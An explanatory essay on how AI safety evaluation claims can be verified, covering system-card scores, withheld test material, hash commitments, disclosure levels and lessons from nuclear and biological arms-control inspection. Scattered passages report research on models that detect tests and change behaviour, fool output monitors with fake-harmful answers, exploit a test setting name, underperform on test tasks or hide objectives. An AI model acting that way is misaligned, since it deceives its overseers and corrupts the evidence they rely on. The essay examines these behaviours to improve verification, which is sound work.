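# Verifying AI Safety Evaluations, and What Happens When Test Results Are Withheld

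## What can be checked in an AI safety evaluation, and what is kept private

AI safety evaluations test AI models for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour. Developers, government institutes and specialist firms run them. Developers use the results to support safety claims, such as that a model gives a novice no real help with a biological weapon, or that its safeguards are good enough for a public release. People outside the company often cannot check these claims because the results, test questions, methods or model are kept private. Some of this secrecy protects the test or the public and some protects only the company, but outsiders cannot always tell which.

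### From a test score to a release

Many safety evaluations test whether a model has a dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes ways to test whether a model could raise risks to public safety, such as by helping someone develop a chemical or biological weapon or mount an advanced cyberattack. The simplest tests are automatically marked question sets. Evaluators also give a model software tools and have it search for a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. They ask experts to probe the model at length, and they compare people using the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a British government tester's account of its first year, includes all of these methods.

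OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September, gives a simple example. OpenAI tested Astra on 322 questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements about it, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Astra scored 55.78%. The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, roughly the score of an expert who does better than four in five of the others.

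It takes several judgements to get from that score to a safety claim, which is a statement that a model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous abilities, has a level called "High". In biology, a model at this level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI ran four tests for this level, found that Astra exceeded the threshold on three, and decided to treat the model as High.

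Astra passes the threshold on three of the four tests, but only two without an adjustment for refusals. Because Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, OpenAI also calculates an adjusted score that counts every refusal as correct. On a set of 60 questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63.33% before the adjustment and 90% after it, against a threshold of 80%. The rule is cautious, and OpenAI published both scores. Readers would not know about the rule if they saw only the "High" rating.

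The last step is deciding whether to release the model given its danger rating. Astra reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company meant to release it anyway because it believed that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. An outsider with the prompts and the model could repeat that measurement, but couldn't check whether the risk was "sufficiently" low, at least until the developer states how much risk it would accept. Reporting standards deal with that kind of disclosure.

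A high score is stronger evidence than a low one. A model that answers hard virology questions it has never seen has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with better prompts, more tools or repeated attempts. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's abilities elicitation, and because it is never complete, OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound. Yet reassuring claims mostly rest on low scores. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical in biology because the model fell short on four tests of biological design and prediction. The company set preliminary thresholds for three of the tests using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admitted that setting them was difficult. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

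### Verification, transparency and trust

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), whose authors worked at AI companies, universities and research institutes, gave an early and full statement of the problem. By then more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could not easily judge whether a company's conduct matched them. The paper made a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on the technology, laws and institutions behind it rather than on the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

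Brundage and colleagues' remedy was for developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough to be false and whose likelihood of being true people can assess using evidence and arguments. They did not mean mathematical proof. Some of the report's sample claims are much easier to check than others. A security auditor can investigate whether a company's cloud services are secure, but it is hard to think of evidence that would refute a promise to act in line with society's interests. Brundage and colleagues thought that people affected by AI deserved to be able to scrutinise such statements. They also expected that a company would have less reason to cut its own precautions if it could confirm its competitors' precautions. They acknowledged that some important claims could never be verified.

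Transparency, verification and trust are easily confused. Transparency means making information available, usually by publishing it. Verification means checking a claim with evidence that does not depend on the word of the party making it. Trust means relying on someone and, according to the 2020 report, should be in proportion to the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any work that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it, and reserves "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true.

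A developer can be transparent about its tests without giving outsiders the means to verify the results. For example, OpenAI's system card discloses a fault in a test of protein binding. The testers meant to hide that each task had only one right answer among five, but some interim versions of the model worked this out from a setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI found this in the transcripts, the records of what the model did during the test, and cited it as one reason for retiring the test. Readers without the transcripts still have to take OpenAI's word that the other tests have no similar fault.

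An outside auditor can also verify an evaluation without much transparency, by examining confidential records and publishing only a conclusion, as financial auditors do. The public then trusts the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the auditor saw enough and had less reason to distort the conclusion. The 2026 paper argues that AI needs this arrangement because publication alone is not enough, since many of the details are rightly confidential and others take an expert to interpret. Companies rarely publish enough for a reader to work out the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or left out a bad result.

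### Who can see what

How much a person can check depends on where that person stands. The usual position is roughly this:

| | Results | Test questions | Methods | Model | Rules of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All of its own | Its own, but not an evaluator's private set | Its own | Everything | Writes them for its own tests |
| Outside evaluator | Its own, and others if the developer shares them | Its own | Its own | What the developer grants | Agrees them with the developer |
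| Government | What law or agreement provides | Those of its own tests | Those of its own tests | What law or agreement provides | Sets or agrees them for its own tests |
| Public | Published scores and summaries | Published sets | An outline | The released product, safeguards included | What the others publish |

An outside evaluator can add a measurement that the developer did not make alone. Irregular, a firm that tests models on offensive security tasks, worked with OpenAI on Astra and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of Irregular's test suites, while its predecessor solved 34. This gives the public a second source of evidence, though Irregular needed OpenAI's cooperation to produce it.

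### Five things to withhold, and why

Results are the most obvious thing to withhold, mainly because a detailed account of where a model helps with an attack, or of how its safeguards fail, is useful to an attacker. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and of their results. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can see where a passage was redacted but not whether a result was left out of the summary altogether, although the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For risks from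 internal use of its models, the developer sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

Test questions are kept private mainly to prevent contamination. If the questions or close copies get into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built an internal version from 20 more recent flaws. Hiding questions from the public doesn't prevent misuse by a developer that has them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure devices attached to AI chips, raises the possibility that a developer might train a model to underperform on particular test tasks, or to behave safely only on those.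 OpenAI calls the 60 laboratory questions mentioned above uncontaminated because it wrote them in-house with a partner, Gryphon Scientific, and never published them. That protects well against accidental leaks into training data, but outsiders must trust that OpenAI hasn't deliberately trained its models for these questions.

Methods include the prompts and tools used in a test, the effort put into elicitation, and the threat model, which is the evaluator's account of how an attacker would proceed. The main reasons for keeping methods private are misuse and national security. The AI Security Institute notes that detailed work on threats often needs highly sensitive information about how harm could be caused and who might cause it, and developers already withhold details of their threat models for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Without information about methods, readers cannot tell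 whether a low score means that the model lacks a capability or that the evaluator did too little to elicit it.

Developers also limit outsiders' access to the model. They guard the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because a thief who copied them would have the model, and they guard the design as a trade secret. Ordinary users get a version with its safeguards on, which can be a poor guide to what the model does without them. OpenAI's published ExploitBench results for Astra come from restricted access, not from the default product, and for several of its biology tests the company used a "helpful-only" version, which outsiders cannot simply buy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny, and that secure facilities can provide this access with limited loss of security.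 It also notes a gap between the secure arrangements that are possible and those in place.

The rules of the test are the easiest part to overlook. They include the pass mark, how refusals are treated, the test date and who may publish what. An evaluator may keep the marking criteria private so that nobody can train a model to meet them. A government may keep a threshold private because it would reveal what the government fears, a problem that is especially acute when states test in secret. Much of the rest is commercially confidential. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developers typically give outsiders access to non-public information through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. If a developer could have blocked publication, a favourable report is weaker evidence, because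 an unfavourable one might not have been released.

### Fixing a secret in advance

A simple tool called a commitment can protect information that needs to stay secret only for a while. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and even the smallest change gives a different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint, or to recover a file from its fingerprint if the file is too long and varied to guess.

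Suppose an evaluator wants to keep its questions private until after a test but expects people to suspect it of moving the pass mark. In March it puts the questions, the marking scheme and the pass mark of 31% into one file and publishes the file's fingerprint, or hash. It runs the test in June. In September it retires the questions and publishes the file, so anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the one from March. If the evaluator had changed the pass mark from 31% to 60%, the fingerprints would not match. If the secret is short, such as the word "pass", the evaluator has to add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, a reader could hash the likely answers and see which one matches.

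Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses commitments for security flaws that its models find in other people's software. Anthropic reports that its public ledger held 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. At first, an entry shows only a fingerprint and a date. Once Anthropic has told the software's maintainers about the flaw, the entry also shows how severe it is. When the time for private repair runs out, the entry also shows the project's name and the type of flaw. Readers can then usually download the original record and check it against the fingerprint, following the steps in Anthropic's *About this dashboard*.

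The ledger also shows the limits of the method. A matching fingerprint proves that a record has not changed, but not that it is true. The dates come from Anthropic's own files and can be earlier than the day a fingerprint first appeared, so a reader who cares about timing needs an independently saved copy of the page. Anyone can also commit to several versions of a file and later reveal only the convenient one. Anthropic's rule against removing fingerprints helps with this, because readers can count the entries that stay closed. If the company withdraws a finding before the reveal, however, readers cannot learn its contents.

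## Stating a safety claim so that outsiders can test it

Outsiders can test a safety claim only if some possible result would count against it. When Meta released its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024, it reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Uplift is the extra help a model gives beyond existing tools. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that readers cannot tell whether Meta tested the model with its safeguards on or off. Meta's statement also did not specify how much uplift would count as meaningful, so almost any result would have been consistent with it.

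A testable version of the claim includes more detail. For example, with invented figures, a company might report that novices using version 4.1 of its model, with refusals removed, scored 1.4 times as high on a planning task as novices with only internet search. It would add that both groups had three days, that specialists coached the first group in prompting the model, and that outside experts marked the plans without knowing who had written them. It would also report that it had set a limit of 2 times the search-only score beforehand, explained why, and promised to hold back the release if the result reached that limit.

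### What to specify

A safety claim has to name the exact version of the model that was tested and list the safeguards that were running. The model's name alone is not enough, because developers test snapshots from training, near-final candidates and versions that don't refuse requests, and then release a product with filters and monitoring around it. A result for one of these is only indirect evidence about the others.

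Bowen and colleagues want developers to report results with the safeguards off and with them on. Tests without safeguards estimate what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its refusals, and tests with safeguards estimate what an ordinary user could get from it. The two results together lead to different decisions:

| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
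|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a stronger model |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe as a guarded online service, but not with public weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, they rarely found results both with and without safeguards. Google gave only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but didn't say how often it still refused. OpenAI compared results with and without safeguards in its o1 report.

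Test conditions include the tools, the time allowed and the format of the questions. Format alone can hide a difference between models. For its 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used a form of SecureBio's virology test with only one right answer to pick, which was easier than the form it later used for Astra. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio ran the harder form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier form may have been too easy to separate the two models.

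A safety threshold needs a number and a reason for choosing it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives much of what a reader needs. It describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had basic internet resources, and others also had the model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. Anthropic had registered in advance that an average score of 80% in the group using the model would indicate a dangerous ability, and it took scores below 50% to mean that several key steps were wrong. It also treated an improvement of 2.8 times or less as acceptable and five times or more as a significant added risk.

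Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic's staff averaged 27% and 57%. Average scores were about 2.1 times as high with the model in both groups, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below its limit of 2.8 times. The average scores with the model were in the undecided zone between 50% and 80%, so the conclusion depends on that limit, which Anthropic took from an analysis of the threat. Without that analysis, a reader can check that 2.1 is less than 2.8 but not whether 2.8 is the right limit.

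A safety claim should explain how the answers were scored, including who marked them, by what criteria, and how often the markers disagreed. It should also give the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty. If an outsider did the testing, readers need to know about the tester too. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary that includes the tester's identity and access to the model. It reports that most published evaluations omit testers' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

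Finally, the developer should write down before the test what result would change its mind. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies mostly leave this out. In spring 2025, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Yet o3 matched or beat the human experts on three of the four biology tests in the report, and OpenAI did not explain what score would have shown that the model could give novices this help.

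A safety claim can rest on good evidence and still be poorly argued. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clear but objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places. Readers can raise such objections only if the developer sets out the steps from its results to its conclusion.

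### What developers' reports contain

Reed and colleagues checked how much of this information appeared in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist they had helped write for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Two of the three researchers usually scored each test separately, and all three settled disagreements. The companies could comment before the scores became final.

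Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven. Individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

All three reports lacked a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what would have refuted the conclusion. A sample question matters most when the test set is private. Anthropic described one set as 33 questions about biological weapons and steps in making them, so a reader cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one question with the dangerous details removed, which carries little risk of contamination. If elicitation details would help attackers or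 competitors, they suggest showing the full account to an independent party that can vouch for it.

Other gaps would have been easy to fill. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one of the six, the experts took a harder version than Gemini did, so that comparison is biased in Gemini's favor.

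Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, which they chose because they were unusually detailed. Reporting has since improved in places. For example, OpenAI's 2026 report on Astra gives both an expert average and a warning line for the virology test.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. The companies tended to publish the results of capability and risk tests, but without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

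The fall from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added companies. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM's score of 95, against 14 for xAI and Midjourney, suggests that disclosure depends heavily on how much a company cares about it.

Academic papers have a similar problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%.

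### When two testers get different scores

Poor elicitation can lower a score by more than a new generation of model raises it. METR's RE-Bench is a set of research-engineering tasks, scored so that the starting solution given to the model gets 0 and a human expert's solution gets 1. Anthropic ran modified versions of four of these tasks for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet report. The new model averaged 0.24, which was 0.03 more than its predecessor's 0.21. Stein-Perlman noticed that METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the predecessor on the same four tasks, 0.30 more than Anthropic did.

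Anthropic had warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but the published information doesn't show why the scores differ. Anthropic's changes to the tasks may explain part of the gap. The scoring method may explain more, since METR has reported the best of several runs on RE-Bench, while Anthropic reported an average. Anthropic's conclusion that the model was below expert level would still hold at a score of 0.51, but a reader who saw only 0.21 would have thought the model much further from that level.

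The number of attempts can matter just as much. A model that solves a task on 10% of independent tries has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then allowed several attempts and reported about 0.72. In another case that Stein-Perlman describes, outside researchers improved the elicitation on one of Meta's cybersecurity tests, and the score rose from 5% to 100%. He picked these cases because they were bad, so they do not show how common the problem is. Still, a developer that relies on a low score should also report any higher score someone else has obtained on the same tasks, and explain the difference.

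The RE-Bench scores are out of date. Stanford's *RE-Bench* table lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.97 on a pass-or-fail version of the tasks, so developers can no longer use RE-Bench to argue that their best models lack the abilities it tests.

### The claim inventory and three levels of disclosure

In May 2026, four Oxford researchers proposed a rule for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). They argue that scientists in most machine-learning research expect more disclosure when more depends on a result, but that the reverse is often true in frontier safety. They call this an evidential inversion. A paper on image recognition usually comes with code, a model and a fixed test set, while a claim that experts found a model gave no dangerous help with biological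 weapons may come with only a few sentences.

The pattern is plausible, but Vishwarupe and colleagues judged it by broad types of claim and did not count how many individual claims others could reproduce. They also cite the Transparency Index, which covers much besides safety tests, including energy use and training data. Some inversion is also expected, because tests for the worst dangers contain the most dangerous material. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that authors will have to keep some of it private, and ask how strong a claim those authors may then make.

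Under the proposal, any paper that makes a frontier safety claim would have to include a claim inventory. A bare score, such as a refusal rate of 94%, counts as a safety claim only when authors use it to argue that a model is safe enough, below a threshold or ready for release. The inventory would also be compulsory for any paper that tests for help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattack, self-replication or strategic deception, so that authors could not avoid the rule by leaving out the conclusion.

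For each claim, the authors would list the material needed to evaluate it, the level of disclosure they want and the main uncertainties. They would also state which version they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, and which tools, filters and scoring systems were part of the setup. A claim that didn't state its scope in this way would count as limited, however much else the authors disclosed.

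| Level | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, marking rules, model version and instructions for a rerun | Full empirical support |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Full evidence to approved reviewers, and a public summary with reasons for redactions | Strong but qualified support |
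| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim and the reasons for the restriction | Context only, not a threshold or release decision |

The restricted level, the most demanding part of the proposal, applies when authors cannot show their evidence even in confidence. They may still mention the claim, but they may not use it to say that a model is below a danger threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this right-scaling. The rule can be hard on careful testers, because a government laboratory might run an excellent test on classified material and still have to publish only a weak claim. Without the rule, though, readers would have to accept the full claim on the laboratory's word.

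Reviewers could challenge the authors' choice of level, and the conference could reject a paper that claimed the controlled level in bad faith. In the first year, NeurIPS would add only the inventory, the scope statement and the choice of level to its existing checklist. A confidential panel would follow as a pilot, limited to five papers per conference.

Critics might say that AI companies can influence policy without a conference and would respond to stricter rules by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that company publications lack. This reply is weak for system cards, which companies publish themselves and which contain many of the claims behind releases. But the inventory can be used without a conference, since a developer could attach one to a system card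 and a regulator could ask for one.

### A worked example with 2,400 prompts

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the inventory with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper's main claim is that, after safety training, the model's results on 2,400 private prompts stay below a threshold for medium uplift with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Confidential reviewers see the evidence, so this claim is at the controlled level. The second claim is that the training raised refusals on a public set of prompts from 71% to 94%, which anyone could check. The third is that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalation in incidents. Reviewers cannot see that evidence, so the claim can serve only as context.

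The scope statement describes an offline test of a launch candidate with its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards off. The test used plain prompts and did not let the model work as an agent with tools. The reviewers received the prompts, the marking rules, the score for each prompt and the reasons for the threshold. They found the main claim adequately supported within its scope, with three caveats. An AI judge had disagreed with the majority of human markers on about 8% of a 200-answer sample, the test did not cover agents, and nobody had checked whether the model recognised that it was in a test.

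The first caveat could change the result a great deal. The example does not give the number of dangerous answers, but suppose the judge found none. If the model gives a dangerous answer to a fraction *p* of prompts like these, the chance of seeing none in 2,400 is (1 − *p*)^2400. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.125%, so this is the 95% upper bound on *p*. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives the same figure. The test would then support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the model answers dangerously less than about once in 800 prompts.

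This calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If people disagreed with the judge on 8% of the whole set, that would be 192 answers. If the judge passed every answer, each disagreement would be an answer that people considered dangerous and the judge did not. The model might then have given as many as 192 dangerous answers, which is 64 times the supposed upper bound. The real number could be much lower if the 200-answer sample was deliberately filled with difficult cases. It could also be higher, because a random sample of 200 with 8% disagreement is compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 13%.

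More human marking would help, but it would take a lot. If people checked 600 randomly chosen answers and found none dangerous, the upper bound would be 0.5%. To get back to 0.125%, they would have to check all 2,400.

The bound would not guarantee safety against attackers even if the judge were perfect. At a rate of 0.125%, someone who tried 1,000 independent prompts of the same kind would have about a 71% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. A determined attacker would also look for prompts unlike those in the test.

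### Claims that tests of behaviour cannot settle

The reviewers' third caveat, that the model may have recognised the test, is harder to deal with. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Models can also mislead the software that marks their answers. In a 2025 study by Alexander Panfilov and colleagues, some models responded to harmful requests with answers that looked harmful but were deliberately wrong. These answers fooled every monitor tested that judged only a model's output, so failed attacks were counted as successful.

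In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests cannot verify some safety claims. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that has none.

How much this matters depends on how well the model hides its objective. Suppose a model with a hidden objective reveals it in one test out of 100, independently each time. It would almost certainly fail at least one of 2,400 tests, so a clean record would be strong evidence that it had no such objective. If it revealed the objective once in 1,000 tests, it would have about a 9% chance of a clean record. At once in 10,000, the chance would be 79%, and a clean record would be very weak evidence. For a model that always recognises a test, more tests of the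 same kind would add no evidence. Seth and Sankarapu's argument holds strictly only for that last model, but it also matters in practice for models that rarely reveal their objective.

They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the conclusion, though the claim may still be true. They consider behavioural tests enough to show that a model has an ability, or to measure bias and robustness within set limits, but not to show that it lacks a hidden objective or won't deceive. Navaie similarly distinguishes showing what a system can do from showing what nobody can make it do.

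Seth and Sankarapu also argue that governments now demand claims of this second kind, but this argument is weaker than their argument about the evidence. They compared what 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks require with the access that outside evaluators usually get, and called the shortfall an audit gap. They listed California's SB 53 among the worst cases, but that law requires summaries of a developer's risk assessments, which is much less than proof that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu concede that legislators may have deliberately regulated the process and not the outcome. They also checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text.

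They propose that legal texts state what behavioural tests cannot establish, and that evaluators receive evidence from inside the model. A developer would provide results from a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests for a concept in the model's internal activity, and from activation patching, which replaces part of that activity to see whether the behaviour changes. The developer would also provide a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the work inside sealed hardware that protects the model, and publish the outcome even if the results did not hold up.

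The verifier or another independent body would set minimum standards beforehand, such as requiring the probe to rank a positive case above a negative one at least 95% of the time. One earlier experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite gives some reason for optimism, since its probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They think that probes and some activation patching are already feasible in sealed hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that the full procedure is not yet feasible for models above about 400 billion.

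The pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can decide using a separate set of examples. The one Seth and Sankarapu offer, that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, is about behaviour. A claim that a model has no hidden objective is much harder to put in this form, because nobody can assemble examples of an objective they have not thought of. The pilot might therefore strengthen evidence about refusals without settling the claims that motivated it.

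Seth and Sankarapu consider several objections. One is that better behavioural tests, as part of a structured safety argument, should be enough, as they are for aircraft and medical devices. They answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, but that neither is true of frontier AI. Another objection is that methods for looking inside models are too immature. They reply that this is why the pilot should be voluntary.

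Seth and Sankarapu take most seriously the worry that internal evidence would itself be fragile. A probe can give the same answer every time and still track something irrelevant to safety, and a developer could train a model to satisfy it. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this harder but not impossible. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. They also commit to revising their position substantially if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone, or if the internal methods prove no better at catching them.

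Researchers in AI control suggest a different claim. They assume that the model might be working against its developer and design monitoring and restrictions to limit the harm it could do. Seth and Sankarapu see this as a complement to internal evidence, since it doesn't establish whether the model has a hidden objective. But it has a practical advantage for a developer deciding on a release, because testers can build a model that tries to cause harm, run it against the safeguards and count how often the safeguards fail to stop it. The developer can set an acceptable failure rate beforehand, but the result still depends on how good the testers are at making the model attack.

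## Applying the verification rules of arms control and cybersecurity

A developer can state a safety claim precisely and still have good reasons to keep the evidence secret. Arms inspectors and security engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Inspectors check whether a state is complying with a weapons treaty without learning how its weapons work, and security engineers test products whose flaws would help criminals if made public. Several of their rules suit AI evaluations well, but others rely on facts about missiles or software that don't hold for AI models.

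### How inspectors check secret facts

Most verification starts with a declaration, in which a state lists what it has and where. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Under several treaties, the United States and Russia also declared their missiles and bombers to each other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that declarations help even when a state lies, because the lie has to be detailed. If Russia declared only its total number of missiles, an inspector would need to know about many bases to prove the total wrong, but if it declared a number for each base, a visit to one base could be enough.

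Inspectors then make routine visits to the declared sites. They often use simple methods, such as counting items, measuring missiles with a tape, and tipping cans of nuclear material to judge the weight. Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. It also checks random samples and aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

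Random sampling works because the inspected state doesn't know which items the inspectors will choose. If the state has removed material from 10% of a large store of containers, inspectors who check 29 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the affected containers. If it has removed material from only 1%, they have to check 299 for the same chance.

Challenge inspections check places where there should be no prohibited activity. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request one at a site where it suspects a violation. The IAEA has a similar power under the Additional Protocol, a stronger safeguards agreement that it introduced in 1997. In the many states that have accepted the protocol, the IAEA can ask to visit any location, with some qualifications.

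States also monitor each other from a distance, using satellites, radar and instruments that detect shock waves from nuclear tests. Some treaties forbid states from interfering with this monitoring or hiding things from it. A few inspectors have worked much closer. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither group went inside the factory it was watching.

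### The nuclear record and the Soviet biological programme

As of 2023, when Baker's review ends, the strongest inspection system of each main kind had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but few states had tried to cheat under these systems, and nobody can count violations that stayed secret. The weaker systems provide more evidence of what each rule achieves, because some of them failed.

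The IAEA's standard agreements concentrate on declared sites and have worked well there. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under such an agreement. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under these agreements, and the inspections did not reveal them. Iraq came close to making a weapon. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) distinguishes between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. Routine inspections check correctness, but the IAEA had not designed them to check completeness.

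Checking completeness takes much more access. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, it let IAEA inspectors go anywhere at any time to reconstruct the whole programme. The Additional Protocol, which governments agreed to after the discovery in Iraq, gives the IAEA some of this freedom elsewhere. Even so, in 2021 the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared material or activities. Inspectors also need to know where to look, and the IAEA depends on national intelligence agencies for most of its leads.

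Detecting a violation doesn't stop it. The first IAEA inspections in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but years of diplomacy failed to keep it from building nuclear weapons. A global network of sensors later detected all six of its known nuclear tests. The INF Treaty, the 1987 ban on American and Russian intermediate-range missiles, had a joint commission for settling disputes. The commission did not resolve a US accusation that Russia had tested a banned missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that states should raise suspected violations early and in private, before their public positions harden.

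The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but it had no right to send inspectors, and a formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

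Inspectors might have missed the programme even with a right to visit, because biological work is hard to inspect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The plant around it may also contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Negotiators later tried and failed to add an inspection system to the convention, partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality.

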